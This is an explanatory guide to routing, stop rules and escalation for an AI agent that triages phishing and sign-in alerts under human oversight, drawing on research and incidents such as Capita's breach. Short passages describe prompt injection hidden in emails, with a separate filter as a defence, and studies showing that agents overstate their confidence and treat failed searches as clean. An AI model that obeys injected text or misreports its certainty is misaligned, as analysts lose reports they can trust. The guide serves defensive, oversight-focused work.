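The team writes routing rules to decide which cases go to the agent and which go to a person, because nobody can make that decision individually for 600 alerts a day. The ticket system applies the rules when an alert arrives, and a new analyst should be able to apply them by hand and get the same result.

The rules determine only whether the agent or a person works a case first. They don't give the agent more authority over its verdicts, and an analyst in the invented team still approves every one.

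### The order of the rules

The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that fits a case decides where it goes. The list starts with the exclusions, the cases that always go to a person. The next rules send the agent the classes of case in which it has passed its test. All other cases go to a person.

The order of the rules matters when a case fits more than one. Suppose someone reports a phishing email sent to the finance director. Phishing is a class the agent has passed, but the finance director is on the list of people whose cases an analyst handles. If the class rule came first, the email would go to the agent despite the exclusion. The last rule sends any remaining case to a person, so a kind of alert that nobody foresaw can't reach the agent by accident.

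Each rule has to use facts that are in the ticket before the agent starts. "The case goes to a person if somebody typed a password" works, because the form for reporting an email can include that question. "Serious cases go to a person" doesn't work, because the team can't tell whether a case is serious without investigating it. To test the wording, the team can give two new analysts the same 50 old cases and compare where each analyst sends them.

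The team should also apply the draft rules to the cases from the shadow run to see how many cases each rule sends to a person instead of the agent, and how many of those the agent got wrong. This also gives new figures for the reliability sheet, which still counts the excluded cases. Exclusions can't increase the number of attacks the agent misses, but they can raise its miss rate if they mostly remove attacks it would have caught.

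### Cases that go straight to a person

Cases where the harm could be severe or hard to reverse should go to a person. For example, if an employee reports an email and says he has already paid the invoice in it, somebody has to phone the bank immediately, whatever the agent would conclude about the email, because the bank may still be able to stop the transfer. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an agent's authority should narrow as actions become harder to reverse or affect more of the organisation, and that some actions should be off limits to it. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it matches regulators' advice on choosing the first class of cases.

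Cases involving executives or critical systems should go to a person because a missed attack there does much more harm. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, a 0.1% chance of an attack is enough to justify an analyst's time. Attackers also write to executives individually, and testing the agent on ordinary mail is weak evidence of how it will handle those emails. The rule should list names and machines, since analysts interpret "senior staff" differently. Slankamenac thinks an organisation's leaders should say which processes must not be interrupted, and their answer is a good start for the list of systems.

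The agent's usual error rate doesn't apply during an incident. In the shadow run, 10% of reported emails were malicious and one benign verdict in 263 was wrong. If half of the reports during an attack are malicious and the agent is just as accurate, one benign verdict in 30 will be wrong. An email that looks trivial may also show the analysts how the attacker got in. So anything that involves an account, machine or sender in an open incident goes to the analyst who leads the response.

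The law may require a person to decide some cases, such as an alert that an employee copied customer files before resigning, which could end in dismissal. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. These requirements vary by country and industry, so a lawyer, not the security team, should write this rule.

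Some cases may need to go to a person because the agent has seen too few like them. By the rule of three, the agent needs 60 harmful cases without a miss to show a miss rate below 5%, and a detection rule that went live last week may have produced only two. Mail from a newly acquired company has the same problem. These exclusions should have a review date. Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it* describes how the company, which sells a customer-service agent, sent all pricing questions to its staff while prices were changing often, then returned them to the agent after writing better material for it. Fin advises keeping a list of every exclusion and its review date.

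A check for missing data needs to run before the agent does. If the sign-in logs are two hours late, a search for recent sign-ins will return nothing, and the agent cannot tell that the records are delayed. Ordinary software can compare the time of the newest record in each source with the current time and hold back the cases that depend on a late source.

Prompt injection, which is text an attacker has written to steer the agent, is the hardest of these to turn into a rule. It can come in an email, a web page or a log entry. The team can't withhold everything an attacker may have written from the agent, because that would rule out every phishing email. It can withhold messages that seem to address an automated reader and messages that its filter can't fully read. The filter must be separate from the agent, since a successful injection might also stop the agent from reporting it. No filter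 will catch everything, so the agent's narrow, read-only permissions still have to limit the damage.

### When the agent has to stop

Routing happens before the investigation, but some problems appear only during it, so the agent also needs rules for when to stop and hand the case to a person as uncertain.

The simplest reason to hand a case to a person is that a tool has failed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, points out that an early error carries into the later steps and is almost impossible to locate from the final text, so stopping at the failure is better than letting the agent work around it. To do this, the system must distinguish a search that failed from one that found nothing. In AIDA, the multi-agent design from the ALERT-BENCH study, a component without a language model runs every search, retries temporary failures and records whether each search found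 something, found nothing or failed.

An empty search is more dangerous, because agents tend to treat it as a sign that nothing happened, as they did in ALERT-BENCH. The agent may correct an obvious slip, such as the wrong hour, and search again. If the search is still empty, the agent should hand the case to a person unless other evidence explains the activity.

A short checklist for benign verdicts enforces this. For a sign-in, it might require the device's history, the result of the second login step and any recent change to the mailbox's forwarding rules. If one is missing, the software changes "benign" to "uncertain". AIDA's designers had a similar aim. Tsegai and colleagues found that AIDA made an average of 4.8 tool calls before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. In the five common designs, the two numbers were within about 25% of each other, even though only a dismissal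 ends the investigation.

Evidence can also conflict. A reputation service may list a web address as clean even though it was registered yesterday. The agent should pass both facts to a person rather than try to resolve the conflict, because the designs in ALERT-BENCH often abandoned correct verdicts after further reasoning. But nearly every case contains some mild contradiction, so the rule has to name the pairs of checks whose disagreement sends a case to a person.

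The limit on time and tool calls keeps the agent from searching endlessly. AIDA may make five calls in a round and has at most three rounds. With extra rounds, GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven wrong conclusions and didn't change any right ones to wrong, but a much smaller model corrected 18 and changed 33 right ones to wrong. AIDA has to give a verdict in its last round because a benchmark requires an answer for every alert, whereas an agent in a SOC can hand the case to a person instead.

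Finally, the agent has to stop when the next step needs a permission it doesn't have. The system blocks the action, records the attempt and passes the case to an analyst.

### Deciding when the agent is too unsure

All of these stops depend on events that software can observe. A team may also want the agent to hand over a case when nothing has gone wrong but the verdict is doubtful, which requires a way to measure that doubt.

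The easiest measure to obtain is a confidence figure that the agent writes beside its verdict. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared such figures with the results on 100 programming tasks. After each task, another agent built on the same model inspected the work and estimated the chance that it was right. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which had succeeded on 35% of the tasks. It was 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had succeeded on 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which had succeeded on 27%.

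A routing rule can work even if the agent is overconfident, as long as its confidence figures rank the cases correctly. If wrong verdicts came with 85% and right ones with 95%, the team could set its cut-off at 90%. Researchers measure ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher figure than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58. A standard statistical correction removed nearly all of the GPT model's overconfidence, but it wouldn't help to route cases because it left them in the same order.

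A drop in confidence during the work was no more useful. Claude's confidence fell between the early and late stages of 97% of its tasks, so a rule that handed a case to a person whenever confidence dropped would have handed over almost all of them. The drop was also slightly larger on the tasks Claude went on to solve than on the ones it failed.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models for an answer and a confidence rating, then showed each model its answer and let it either commit to it or say "I don't know". The rating predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, so a stated confidence of 95% may mainly indicate that the model would give the same answer again. The probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer predicted correctness better than the rating did in the four models where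 he could test this on multiple-choice questions, but many vendors don't give customers access to those probabilities.

The results are mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested overestimated its success on short programming tasks, though most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. *ConfTriage* (2026) let a language model settle 76.5% of a set of lung-nodule cases and passed the less certain ones to a specialist model. The paper still recommends auditing the language model's stated confidence and providing a route back to a human reader before clinical use.

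Training can also improve an agent's confidence figures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on tasks in a simulated household, rewarding it for confidence that matched the outcome. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A SOC would need that second ability to find the wrong verdict among similar emails, since the first mostly repeats what the reliability sheet already shows.

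None of these experiments involved security alerts. In the only published AIDA investigation with confidence figures, the agent wrongly concluded with 95% confidence that seven harmless mail logins were an attack. AIDA's challenger caught that error, but it raised only weak objections to the seven attacks that AIDA missed, so a rule based on the strength of its objections would have caught none of them.

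### Disagreement between repeated runs

The team can also have the agent investigate the same case several times and treat different answers as a warning. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared this kind of disagreement with stated confidence on 100 questions that required an agent to combine facts from several documents. For three models, disagreement identified wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.74, while stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

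Suppose the invented team takes a closer look at the least certain tenth of its phishing verdicts, or 30 a day. With an AUROC of 0.55, those 30 would contain about one of the day's nine wrong verdicts, hardly more than a random sample would. With an AUROC of 0.74, they would contain about three, which is better but still leaves six wrong verdicts without a closer look. Both estimates assume that the scores follow a normal distribution.

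When an agent's repeated runs disagree, handing the case to a person works better than taking the majority answer. On a larger set of 200 questions, taking the majority answer of three runs improved the accuracy of Mehta's agents by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for three of the four models, but those models answered only 54–62% of the questions. The fourth model barely improved.

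ALERT-BENCH has a similar pattern. The design that took a majority vote of three runs missed 54.2% of the attacks. If an alert had closed only when all five designs dismissed it, 26 of the 225 attacks would have got through, compared with 91 for the best single design. But analysts would have received 143 false alarms instead of one, and every alert would have needed five investigations.

Repeated runs can't reveal an error that the agent makes every time. In Mehta's data, 61% of Claude's errors were of this kind, though some answers counted as wrong only because of spelling. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) likewise found moderate agreement between runs on tasks that an agent never solved. The invented agent's trouble with payment requests is probably such an error, since the agent has no link to investigate on any run.

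### A model trained to decide when to defer

Learned deferral uses a second model to decide which cases the first one should pass to a person. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for security alerts. Four conventional classifiers assigned each alert a severity, and the second model either accepted it or sent the alert to an analyst and learned from the analyst's answer. The researchers simulated twelve weeks with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, and compared the model with a fixed rule that accepted a severity whenever three of the four classifiers agreed.

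On the critical alerts in one dataset, the classifiers alone were right 62% of the time, the fixed rule 60% and the trained model 100%. The 100% covers only the 63% of critical alerts that the trained model had time to process. The rest kept the severity the classifiers had assigned, so accuracy with the trained model over all critical alerts was about 86%. On a second dataset, where nearly all critical alerts were processed, the trained model was right 98% of the time, the fixed rule 86% and the classifiers alone 84%.

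The model learns from the analyst's answers, and the simulated analyst was always right. At about 13 handovers an hour, the model received some 26,000 answers. The invented team will have that many approvals of phishing and sign-in verdicts within two months, but they are poor training data because reviewers who see a benign verdict may miss half of the errors. A model trained on such approvals would learn to leave the cases with missed errors to the agent. The experiment also used conventional classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method would work with an agent that writes its own searches. It may become the best of the three methods, but a team that is just introducing an agent doesn't yet have the data for it.

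### Checking that a rule can work

A rule for uncertain cases can look sensible and have no effect. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) tested several rules meant to make an agent replace doubtful answers. In one comparison of 60 arithmetic problems, the rules based on checking an answer never replaced one, so the results could not show whether those rules worked. Sethi recommends reporting how often such a rule fires.

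Chowdhury and Tanvir's proposal has the same problem. They would escalate any alert with more than a 9% chance of being an attack, and add a safety rule for highly uncertain alerts below that threshold. But they define "highly uncertain" as a chance between 45% and 55%, so the safety rule can never apply.

Sethi also shows that a test needs enough errors. A rule can only help on cases the agent got wrong, and a standard paired test needs at least six changes, all for the better, to make chance an unlikely explanation. The invented team has 28 missed phishing emails but no missed sign-ins, so it can't tell from its own records whether any measure of doubt would catch a sign-in the agent missed.

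The team therefore relies on the stops that software can detect. Before using disagreement for routing, it reruns the agent on its stored phishing emails to see how many of the 28 missed ones produce a different answer. Stated confidence is already in the shadow-run records, so checking it takes almost no extra work, and the team leaves it out of the rules until it passes that check.

### The invented team's routing table

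The team adopts this table after the longer sign-in trial has reached 300 harmful cases without a miss, which meets the pass mark for sign-ins. The daily numbers are invented and cover the 500 phishing and sign-in cases. All 100 server malware alerts go to a person, whichever rule they match.

| Rule | If the case ... | it goes to ... | Cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | involves an account, machine or sender in an open incident | the analyst leading the incident | 5 |
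| 2 | includes a report that somebody paid, replied, typed a password or opened an attachment | an analyst, ahead of the queue | 6 |
| 3 | concerns a person or system on the critical list | an analyst | 14 |
| 4 | could lead to disciplinary or legal action against an employee | an analyst whom the legal department has named | 1 |
| 5 | contains text that seems to address an automated reader, or that the filter can't read | an analyst | 2 |
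| 6 | depends on a log or mail source that is late or missing | an analyst | 4 |
| 7 | comes from a detection rule, mail system or office that wasn't in the shadow run | an analyst | 8 |
| 8 | is a reported email with no link that asks for a reply or a payment | the agent for evidence, then an analyst who judges it before seeing the verdict | 8 |
| 9 | is any other reported phishing email | the agent | 262 |
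| 10 | is an unusual sign-in | the agent | 190 |
| 11 | is anything else, including every server malware alert | an analyst | 0 |

A second table covers the cases that reach the agent. Whenever the agent stops, the case goes to an analyst marked "uncertain", with the reason.

| The agent stops if ... | Before that, it may ... |
|---|---|
| a tool fails | retry once |
| a search comes back empty and nothing else explains the activity | correct the name or time range and search once more |
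| two checks on the conflict list disagree | do nothing further |
| it has made 15 tool calls or worked for three minutes | do nothing further |
| the next step needs a permission it doesn't have | do nothing further |
| an item on the checklist for benign verdicts is missing | complete the item |

### Three difficult cases

A purchasing clerk reports an email in which a supplier announces new bank details. She has ticked a box on the form to say that she replied yesterday and asked for written confirmation, so rule 2 sends the case to an analyst ahead of the queue. Rule 8 also seems to fit, because the email has no link and the clerk isn't on the critical list, but rule 2 comes first. Her reply makes the case more urgent because, if the sender is a fraudster, he now has a conversation under way and his next message will look more natural. The analyst phones the supplier on the number already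 on file.

The second case is a sign-in from Lisbon by an employee who recently changed her surname. No exclusion applies, so rule 10 sends it to the agent. The agent searches for her devices under the new name, then widens the time range, but finds nothing and hands the case to an analyst. The analyst searches under the old name, finds the laptop the employee has used for two years, and closes the case. The handover turned out to be unnecessary, but the agent was right to stop given the information it had. If this happens often, the team can make the agent search by account number, which doesn't change, and test the new version before using it.

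The table routes the third case badly. At ten o'clock a server malware alert names an engineer's account, and an analyst takes it under rule 11. Twenty minutes later the engineer reports a phishing email. Nobody has declared an incident yet, so rule 1 doesn't apply, and rule 9 sends the email to the agent, which judges it in isolation. But one in five server malware alerts is real, and the email may be how the attacker got in. The team should extend rule 1 to accounts named in any unresolved server malware alert, after counting how many cases this would have moved during the shadow run. Three a day would be manageable. If it were 60 a day because alerts from one busy server list half the company's accounts, the rule would need narrowing.

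### When too much goes to people

Needless handovers take analysts' time away from cases that need a person. Exclusions still tend to accumulate, because handing a case to a person looks safe. In the simulation by Jalalvand and colleagues, the fixed rule used up much of the analyst's time on harmless alerts and left severe ones unchecked. On one dataset, the rule gave 206 high-severity alerts the wrong severity, compared with 4 for the trained model. The rule also produced 48 false alarms, compared with the model's 992, so a manager who looked only at false alarms would have preferred the rule.

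Broad wording is a common cause. Fin warns that a rule such as "escalate when the customer wants to discuss billing" sharply increases handovers, because it also covers many questions the agent could answer. This is a vendor's experience with customer support, and Fin benefits when its agent handles more, but the same thing can easily happen in a SOC. After a fraudulent invoice gets through, the invented team might want a person to check every benign verdict on an email that mentions an invoice. Suppose this rule would have selected 1,120 emails in the shadow run, including 22 of the 28 missed attacks. The narrower pattern, emails with no link that ask for a reply or a payment, selected 120 emails, including 21 of the missed attacks. At the review costs used earlier, the broad rule would spend another $8,000 on checks to catch one more attack worth $2,000.

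A rule can be sound even if most of the cases it hands over turn out to be harmless, because attacks are rare and missing one does far more harm than an unnecessary check. A better test of a rule about doubtful verdicts is whether the agent is wrong more often on the cases the rule selects than on its ordinary benign verdicts, of which one in 263 was wrong. If it isn't, the rule is no better than picking cases at random. This test doesn't suit the exclusions for executives or legal duties, which exist because of the harm an error would cause.

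Some signs appear sooner: the share of cases handed to a person rises from week to week while the number of real attacks among them stays the same, one rule accounts for most of the increase, or analysts close one rule's cases within seconds, which suggests that they have stopped reading them. The team can see these signs only if the system records which rule sent each case to a person. Fin also recommends having staff mark whether each case needed a person. A SOC should treat those marks with some caution, because an analyst who closes a case too quickly will also mark it as not needing one. The team should have a second analyst rework a sample of a rule's cases before narrowing the rule.

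## Making sure that every escalation is picked up

Escalating a case helps only if a person works on it. An analyst should take the case, check the evidence, decide, and close it or hand it to someone more senior. A case can get lost between any two of these steps without anyone noticing, because each person assumes a colleague has it.

### Where cases get lost

A case in a shared queue has no owner, so four analysts can all see it and each leave it for somebody else, especially if it looks tedious. A case can also go unattended when the system assigns it to "the phishing team" or to an analyst who is on holiday.

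An analyst can also acknowledge a case without working on it. Clicking "accept" usually stops the response timer, so an analyst under pressure may accept ten cases at nine o'clock and open the last one after lunch, and the team's figures will still show ten quick responses.

At a shift change, the danger is that a half-finished case gets dropped. The outgoing analyst may know that a supplier has promised to phone back about an invoice, but the ticket only shows "in progress". The incoming analyst assumes somebody is working on the case and leaves it alone.

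Cases also get lost when an analyst sends them back to the agent, perhaps with an extra fact and a request for another search. The ticket is then assigned to the agent again, and if the agent stops for the same reason, the case rejoins the queue as a new arrival. This can happen several times without anyone deciding the case.

Finally, some teams have the ticket system close cases after a set number of days without activity. These are the cases nobody worked, so closing them removes the evidence of the other four failures.

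### A high-priority alert that waited 58 hours

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has documented one such failure in unusual detail. No AI agent was involved, but software sent the alert to a person, as an agent does when it escalates.

On 22 March 2023, an employee of Capita, a British outsourcing company, unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), detection software recognised the activity within ten minutes, raised an alert of the second-highest severity and created a task for an analyst in Capita's SOC. The alert named the device's address and the runbook to follow. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but it didn't isolate the laptop until 58 hours after the alert.

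By then the attacker no longer needed the laptop, having taken over a powerful administrator account in just over four hours. Capita put the laptop back on the network on 28 March after a clean virus scan. Over the next two days the attacker copied nearly a terabyte of data, and on 31 March they locked staff out with ransomware, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). Capita admitted liability and agreed to pay the fine.

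It is partly unclear what happened during the 58 hours. Capita told the ICO that its software had stopped the suspect process at once, and that the SOC had raised a ticket to take the laptop off the network because the SOC couldn't do that immediately itself. The ICO points out that Capita's earlier answers hadn't mentioned the automatic stop. If the later account is right, the SOC did respond, and the case then sat in a second queue. Either way, a measure of "time to first action" could have looked excellent while the attacker moved through the network.

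Capita also said that its SOC was dealing with far more alerts than normal. High-priority alerts were at twice their earlier average that month. But the SOC had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of them in every month since November, and its worst month was January, at 19%, when there were fewer alerts. Capita often had only one analyst per shift. Because most high-priority alerts had been late for months, another late one probably didn't look unusual to anybody.

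The alert's severity never went up either. The ICO thinks the alert should have become top priority once the attack tools on the laptop were identifiable, because attackers often use those tools before deploying ransomware. It concludes that a response within one hour, or at least within four, would probably have contained the attack. Before the settlement, Capita also accepted that its security was inadequate, but the four-hour limit can't be tested.

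### A flagged account that people reviewed and closed

A case can also reach human reviewers promptly and still end in disaster. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. In February 2026, the account holder killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it to the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

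About a dozen OpenAI employees read the conversations and some wanted the police to be told, according to *The chatbot killer* (Financial Express), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Who made the final decision is disputed. People who were at the school claim that investigators recommended a referral and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies this and says that its investigators and lawyers, who report to its chief strategy officer, set and apply the standard for referrals.

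The public record may not settle the matter soon. OpenAI is challenging in court an order to give the province's privacy commissioner documents about its policies and the attacker's use of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that the province is suing the company on the grounds that one call to the police could have prevented the attack. That is hard to judge from outside. Officers had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once removed firearms, so a call might have added little, or it might have given them the information they lacked.

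The changes to the referral rules are better documented. The criteria now allow for users who may be about to commit violence but never mention a target, a method or a time. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and OpenAI promised a direct contact with Canadian police. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, because the attacker had opened a second account that the company found only after the attack. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria.

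OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes an escalation path in which software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer assesses it in context, and a small number of cases go on to a deeper investigation and possibly to the police. OpenAI gives no deadline for any stage and doesn't say who makes the final decision.

Many SOCs have an equivalent of the old threshold. For example, a rule may require proof that an attacker used a stolen password before anyone resets it, but the analyst seldom has that proof in time. A new rule also doesn't help with cases already closed under the old one. Canada's AI minister said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to review earlier flagged cases again, but the company didn't specifically confirm this to the technology news site BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

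### The handover note

When the agent escalates a case, it should leave a note that lets an analyst start at once, without repeating the searches that worked or relying on those that didn't. Here is an invented example for a sign-in that the agent couldn't resolve.

| Part of the note | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Severity and deadline | Severe. Start by 02:28, decide by 03:13. |
| What triggered the case | Sign-in to a sales manager's account at 02:10 from a country where she has never signed in. The password and the second login step were both correct. |
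| What the agent checked | Device history for 90 days: this device is new. Address reputation: no reports, but the service first saw the address yesterday. |
| What it didn't check, or what returned nothing | Mailbox forwarding rules: search failed twice. Travel bookings: the agent has no access. |
| What remains undecided | Is she travelling? Has anyone changed where her mail goes? |
| What has already happened | The ticket system blocked the account at 02:13. Nobody has contacted her. |
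| Agent's verdict | Uncertain |

The row for failed and empty searches matters most, because an agent tends to leave them out of its prose or treat them as signs that nothing is wrong. Ordinary software should fill in that row from the log of tool calls. The open questions should be ones that a person can answer with a phone call or a lookup, because an entry like "Further investigation recommended" doesn't tell the analyst what to do.

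Severity makes a better first line for an escalation note than the agent's verdict. It shows how soon the analyst needs to act, and it can come from facts, such as whose account is involved, rather than from the agent's opinion. In the Microsoft trial, analysts who saw a "benign" verdict missed many more of the planted attacks than those who saw no verdict. So if the agent leans towards benign but stops because a search failed, the note shouldn't reveal that lean until the analyst has recorded a view. A "malicious" verdict did no measurable harm in the trial, though the test was small, and it may help an analyst decide what to open first. The trial didn't compare different orders within a note, so the advice to put severity first is a judgement based on related evidence.

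### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have studied handovers for much longer than security teams have. The best-known method is I-PASS. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* lists its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points and the next steps.

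In the main study, from 2014, Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in nine training programmes for hospital doctors in the United States and Canada. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a separate control group. I-PASS also included training, so a form alone would probably achieve less.

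Later studies also found that structure improves the notes, but its effect on patients is less clear. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues checked 705 electronic handovers for *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022). Eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months, but readmissions, urinary infections and some other complications showed no statistically significant change. These events are uncommon and have many causes, so a study of this size could have missed a real effect. A small audit in Sudan, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, found that every part of the note improved but didn't establish whether patients did better.

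Doctors also stop following the format over time. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

An agent doesn't get tired of filling in a form, so a SOC gets most of the form's benefit without extra work. It would still lack confirmation from the analyst who receives the case. An agent can't hear the analyst repeat the plan, but the ticket system can require the analyst to write a sentence about the next step before it counts the case as acknowledged. This takes a few seconds and makes it much harder to accept ten cases at once.

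### The runbook

The invented team uses the following clauses.

1. Every escalated case has one named owner. The system assigns the case to an analyst who is on duty or on call, never to a team.
2. The owner acknowledges the case by writing down the next step and starting it. Opening the ticket doesn't count.
3. Each case has a deadline for starting and another for deciding. If either passes, the system pages the backup, who becomes the owner. If the backup doesn't answer within 15 minutes, it phones the duty manager.
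4. The owner raises the severity as soon as new facts justify it, for example an attack tool or a second affected account. The shorter deadlines apply from that moment.
5. The case waits in the state that the table below gives. If an account is blocked, the ticket shows who can unblock it.
6. Asking another team or the agent for help doesn't change the owner. A case may go back to the agent once. After that, a senior analyst decides it.
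7. At every shift change, the outgoing and incoming analysts go through every open case. The incoming analyst repeats the next step and the deadline, and becomes the owner. If no shift follows, the on-call analyst takes the severe cases.
8. Only a person may close an escalated case, and the closure needs a verdict and a reason. No case closes because of its age.
9. If an analyst and the person deciding the case disagree about telling the police, a bank or a customer, the ticket records both views and who decided.
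10. When a closed case's account or sender appears in a new case, the new owner reads the old one. When the escalation criteria change, the team lead applies them to cases closed in the past 90 days.

| Severity (invented) | Example | Start work | Decide | While the case waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Sign-in from an unknown device that passed the second login step | Within 15 minutes, day or night | Within 1 hour | Account blocked |
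| Elevated | Request to change a supplier's bank details | Within 1 hour of arrival, or of the day shift's start | Within 4 hours of starting | Payment on hold, account open |
| Routine | Suspicious bulk mail that nobody has opened | Within 5 hours of the day shift's start, or of arrival during it | By the end of the shift | Nothing blocked |

The ICO found no official standard for how quickly to handle each category of alert, so it looked at 16 other security services with similar alerts. Their targets ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour. A four-hour target would have expired at about the time Capita's attacker gained administrator rights.

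The ICO also quotes malware guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST says that malware that spreads by itself can do great damage within minutes or hours and often needs a high-priority response. For malware that tends to affect one machine, it says the response should depend on the value of that machine's data and services. This second test could miss an attack like the one on Capita, which began on a laptop with an ordinary account. A deadline should therefore also depend on what an attacker could reach from the machine.

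Because the agent's tools are read-only, ordinary software blocks accounts under a rule that people have approved. The agent flags about two harmless sign-ins for each real attack, so blocking every flagged account would lock out about two employees for every intruder. A lockout is tolerable for an hour but not for a whole night, particularly for someone who really is travelling, so the team can reasonably block an account only if somebody will decide the case quickly.

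The paging has to work as well. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns that emergency contact lists often name people who have moved on, and that teams sometimes store the procedure in the very system that has failed. The invented team sends its backup a test page once a month and keeps a copy of the runbook outside the ticket system. It will also need that copy when the agent is down.

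### Enough capacity, at the wrong hours

Suppose the agent escalates 3.75 cases an hour around the clock, or 90 a day. Four analysts work on these cases during one eight-hour shift, and each resolves four an hour. Colleagues handle the rest of the queue.

The four analysts can resolve 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 cases a day, which is more than enough. But nobody is on shift for 16 hours of the day, so 16 × 3.75 = 60 cases are waiting when the shift begins. New cases keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by 16 − 3.75 = 12.25 cases an hour and takes 60 / 12.25 = 4.9 hours to clear. If analysts take the oldest case first, the average case waits seven hours before anyone opens it, and one that arrives just after the shift ends waits 16 hours.

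Suppose also that 6 of the 90 are severe, 24 elevated and 60 routine. The table compares three remedies, assuming that every case takes 15 minutes of work.

| Arrangement (invented) | Cases waiting at the start of the day shift | Hours to clear them | Average wait, all cases | Longest wait for a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60 | 4.9 | 7.0 hours | 16 hours |
| A third fewer escalations | 40 | 3.0 | 6.3 hours | 16 hours |
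| On-call analyst paged for severe cases | 56 | 4.6 | 6.4 hours | About 15 minutes |
| Two of the four analysts moved to evening and night | Few on most days | Under 1 on most days | Minutes on most days | About 15 minutes |

Reducing escalations saves the analysts 7.5 hours of work a day, but it barely shortens the wait, because a case that arrives at night still waits until morning, however few others there are. It is also risky, because the quickest way to reduce escalations is to let the agent decide more doubtful cases. The team should narrow only the escalation rules whose handovers have proved unnecessary.

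Paging hardly changes the average either, but it fixes the cases where waiting does the most harm. It means about four calls a night. An analyst who gets up four times can't do a full shift the next day, so the team has to rotate the duty and give time off after it. The team also has to keep the definition of "severe" from widening. If worried managers label twice as many cases severe, the on-call analyst gets eight calls a night and will start to sleep through some of them.

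Moving two analysts to the evening and night adds no hours and nearly eliminates the backlog on an average day. But each of them works alone and can handle four cases an hour, while 3.75 arrive. If one investigation takes four hours, 15 more cases arrive in the meantime, and the analyst has too little spare time to clear them before morning. Capita's SOC often had one person on a shift, and the results were poor. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a similar problem in hospitals, where the night doctor is responsible for more patients, most of them unfamiliar, and has less supervision from senior staff.

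The invented team would do best to combine night cover with paging. The evening and night analysts take severe and elevated cases first, about 20 of the 60, and work on routine ones in the remaining time. A four-hour investigation then delays only five cases that can't wait until morning. If one of those is severe and passes the 15-minute deadline, the system pages the backup. The backup would be paged on a few nights a month rather than four times a night. If the team can't staff nights, it should start with paging.

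## Widening, narrowing and withdrawing the agent's authority

The invented team's agent now handles most phishing reports and sign-ins, and an analyst approves every verdict. Analysts spend hours reading reported emails that are nearly always harmless, so the team will want to let the agent close some phishing reports without approval. The team should decide this for one class of case at a time and be able to reverse the decision the same day.

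### Four stages for one case class

Each case class is at one of four stages. The marks in the table are invented.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to move up | Who approves the move | What sends the class back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Analysts don't see the agent's verdicts | Misses and false alarms within the pass marks | SOC manager | Any change to the agent restarts the count |
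| Drafts | Analysts see the agent's evidence, record a verdict, then see the agent's | Four weeks within the same marks, and analysts who have passed their test | SOC manager | Misses above the pass mark, or evidence that belongs to another case |
| Approval of each verdict | Analysts see the verdict and accept or reject it | 750 benign verdicts checked blind without a miss | Head of security | Misses above the pass mark, or reviewers who catch under half of the planted errors |
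| Automatic closure | Benign verdicts close, and analysts check a sample and work everything else | None (last stage) | None (last stage) | Too many misses in the sample or among planted attacks, or an unexplained change in the agent's verdicts |

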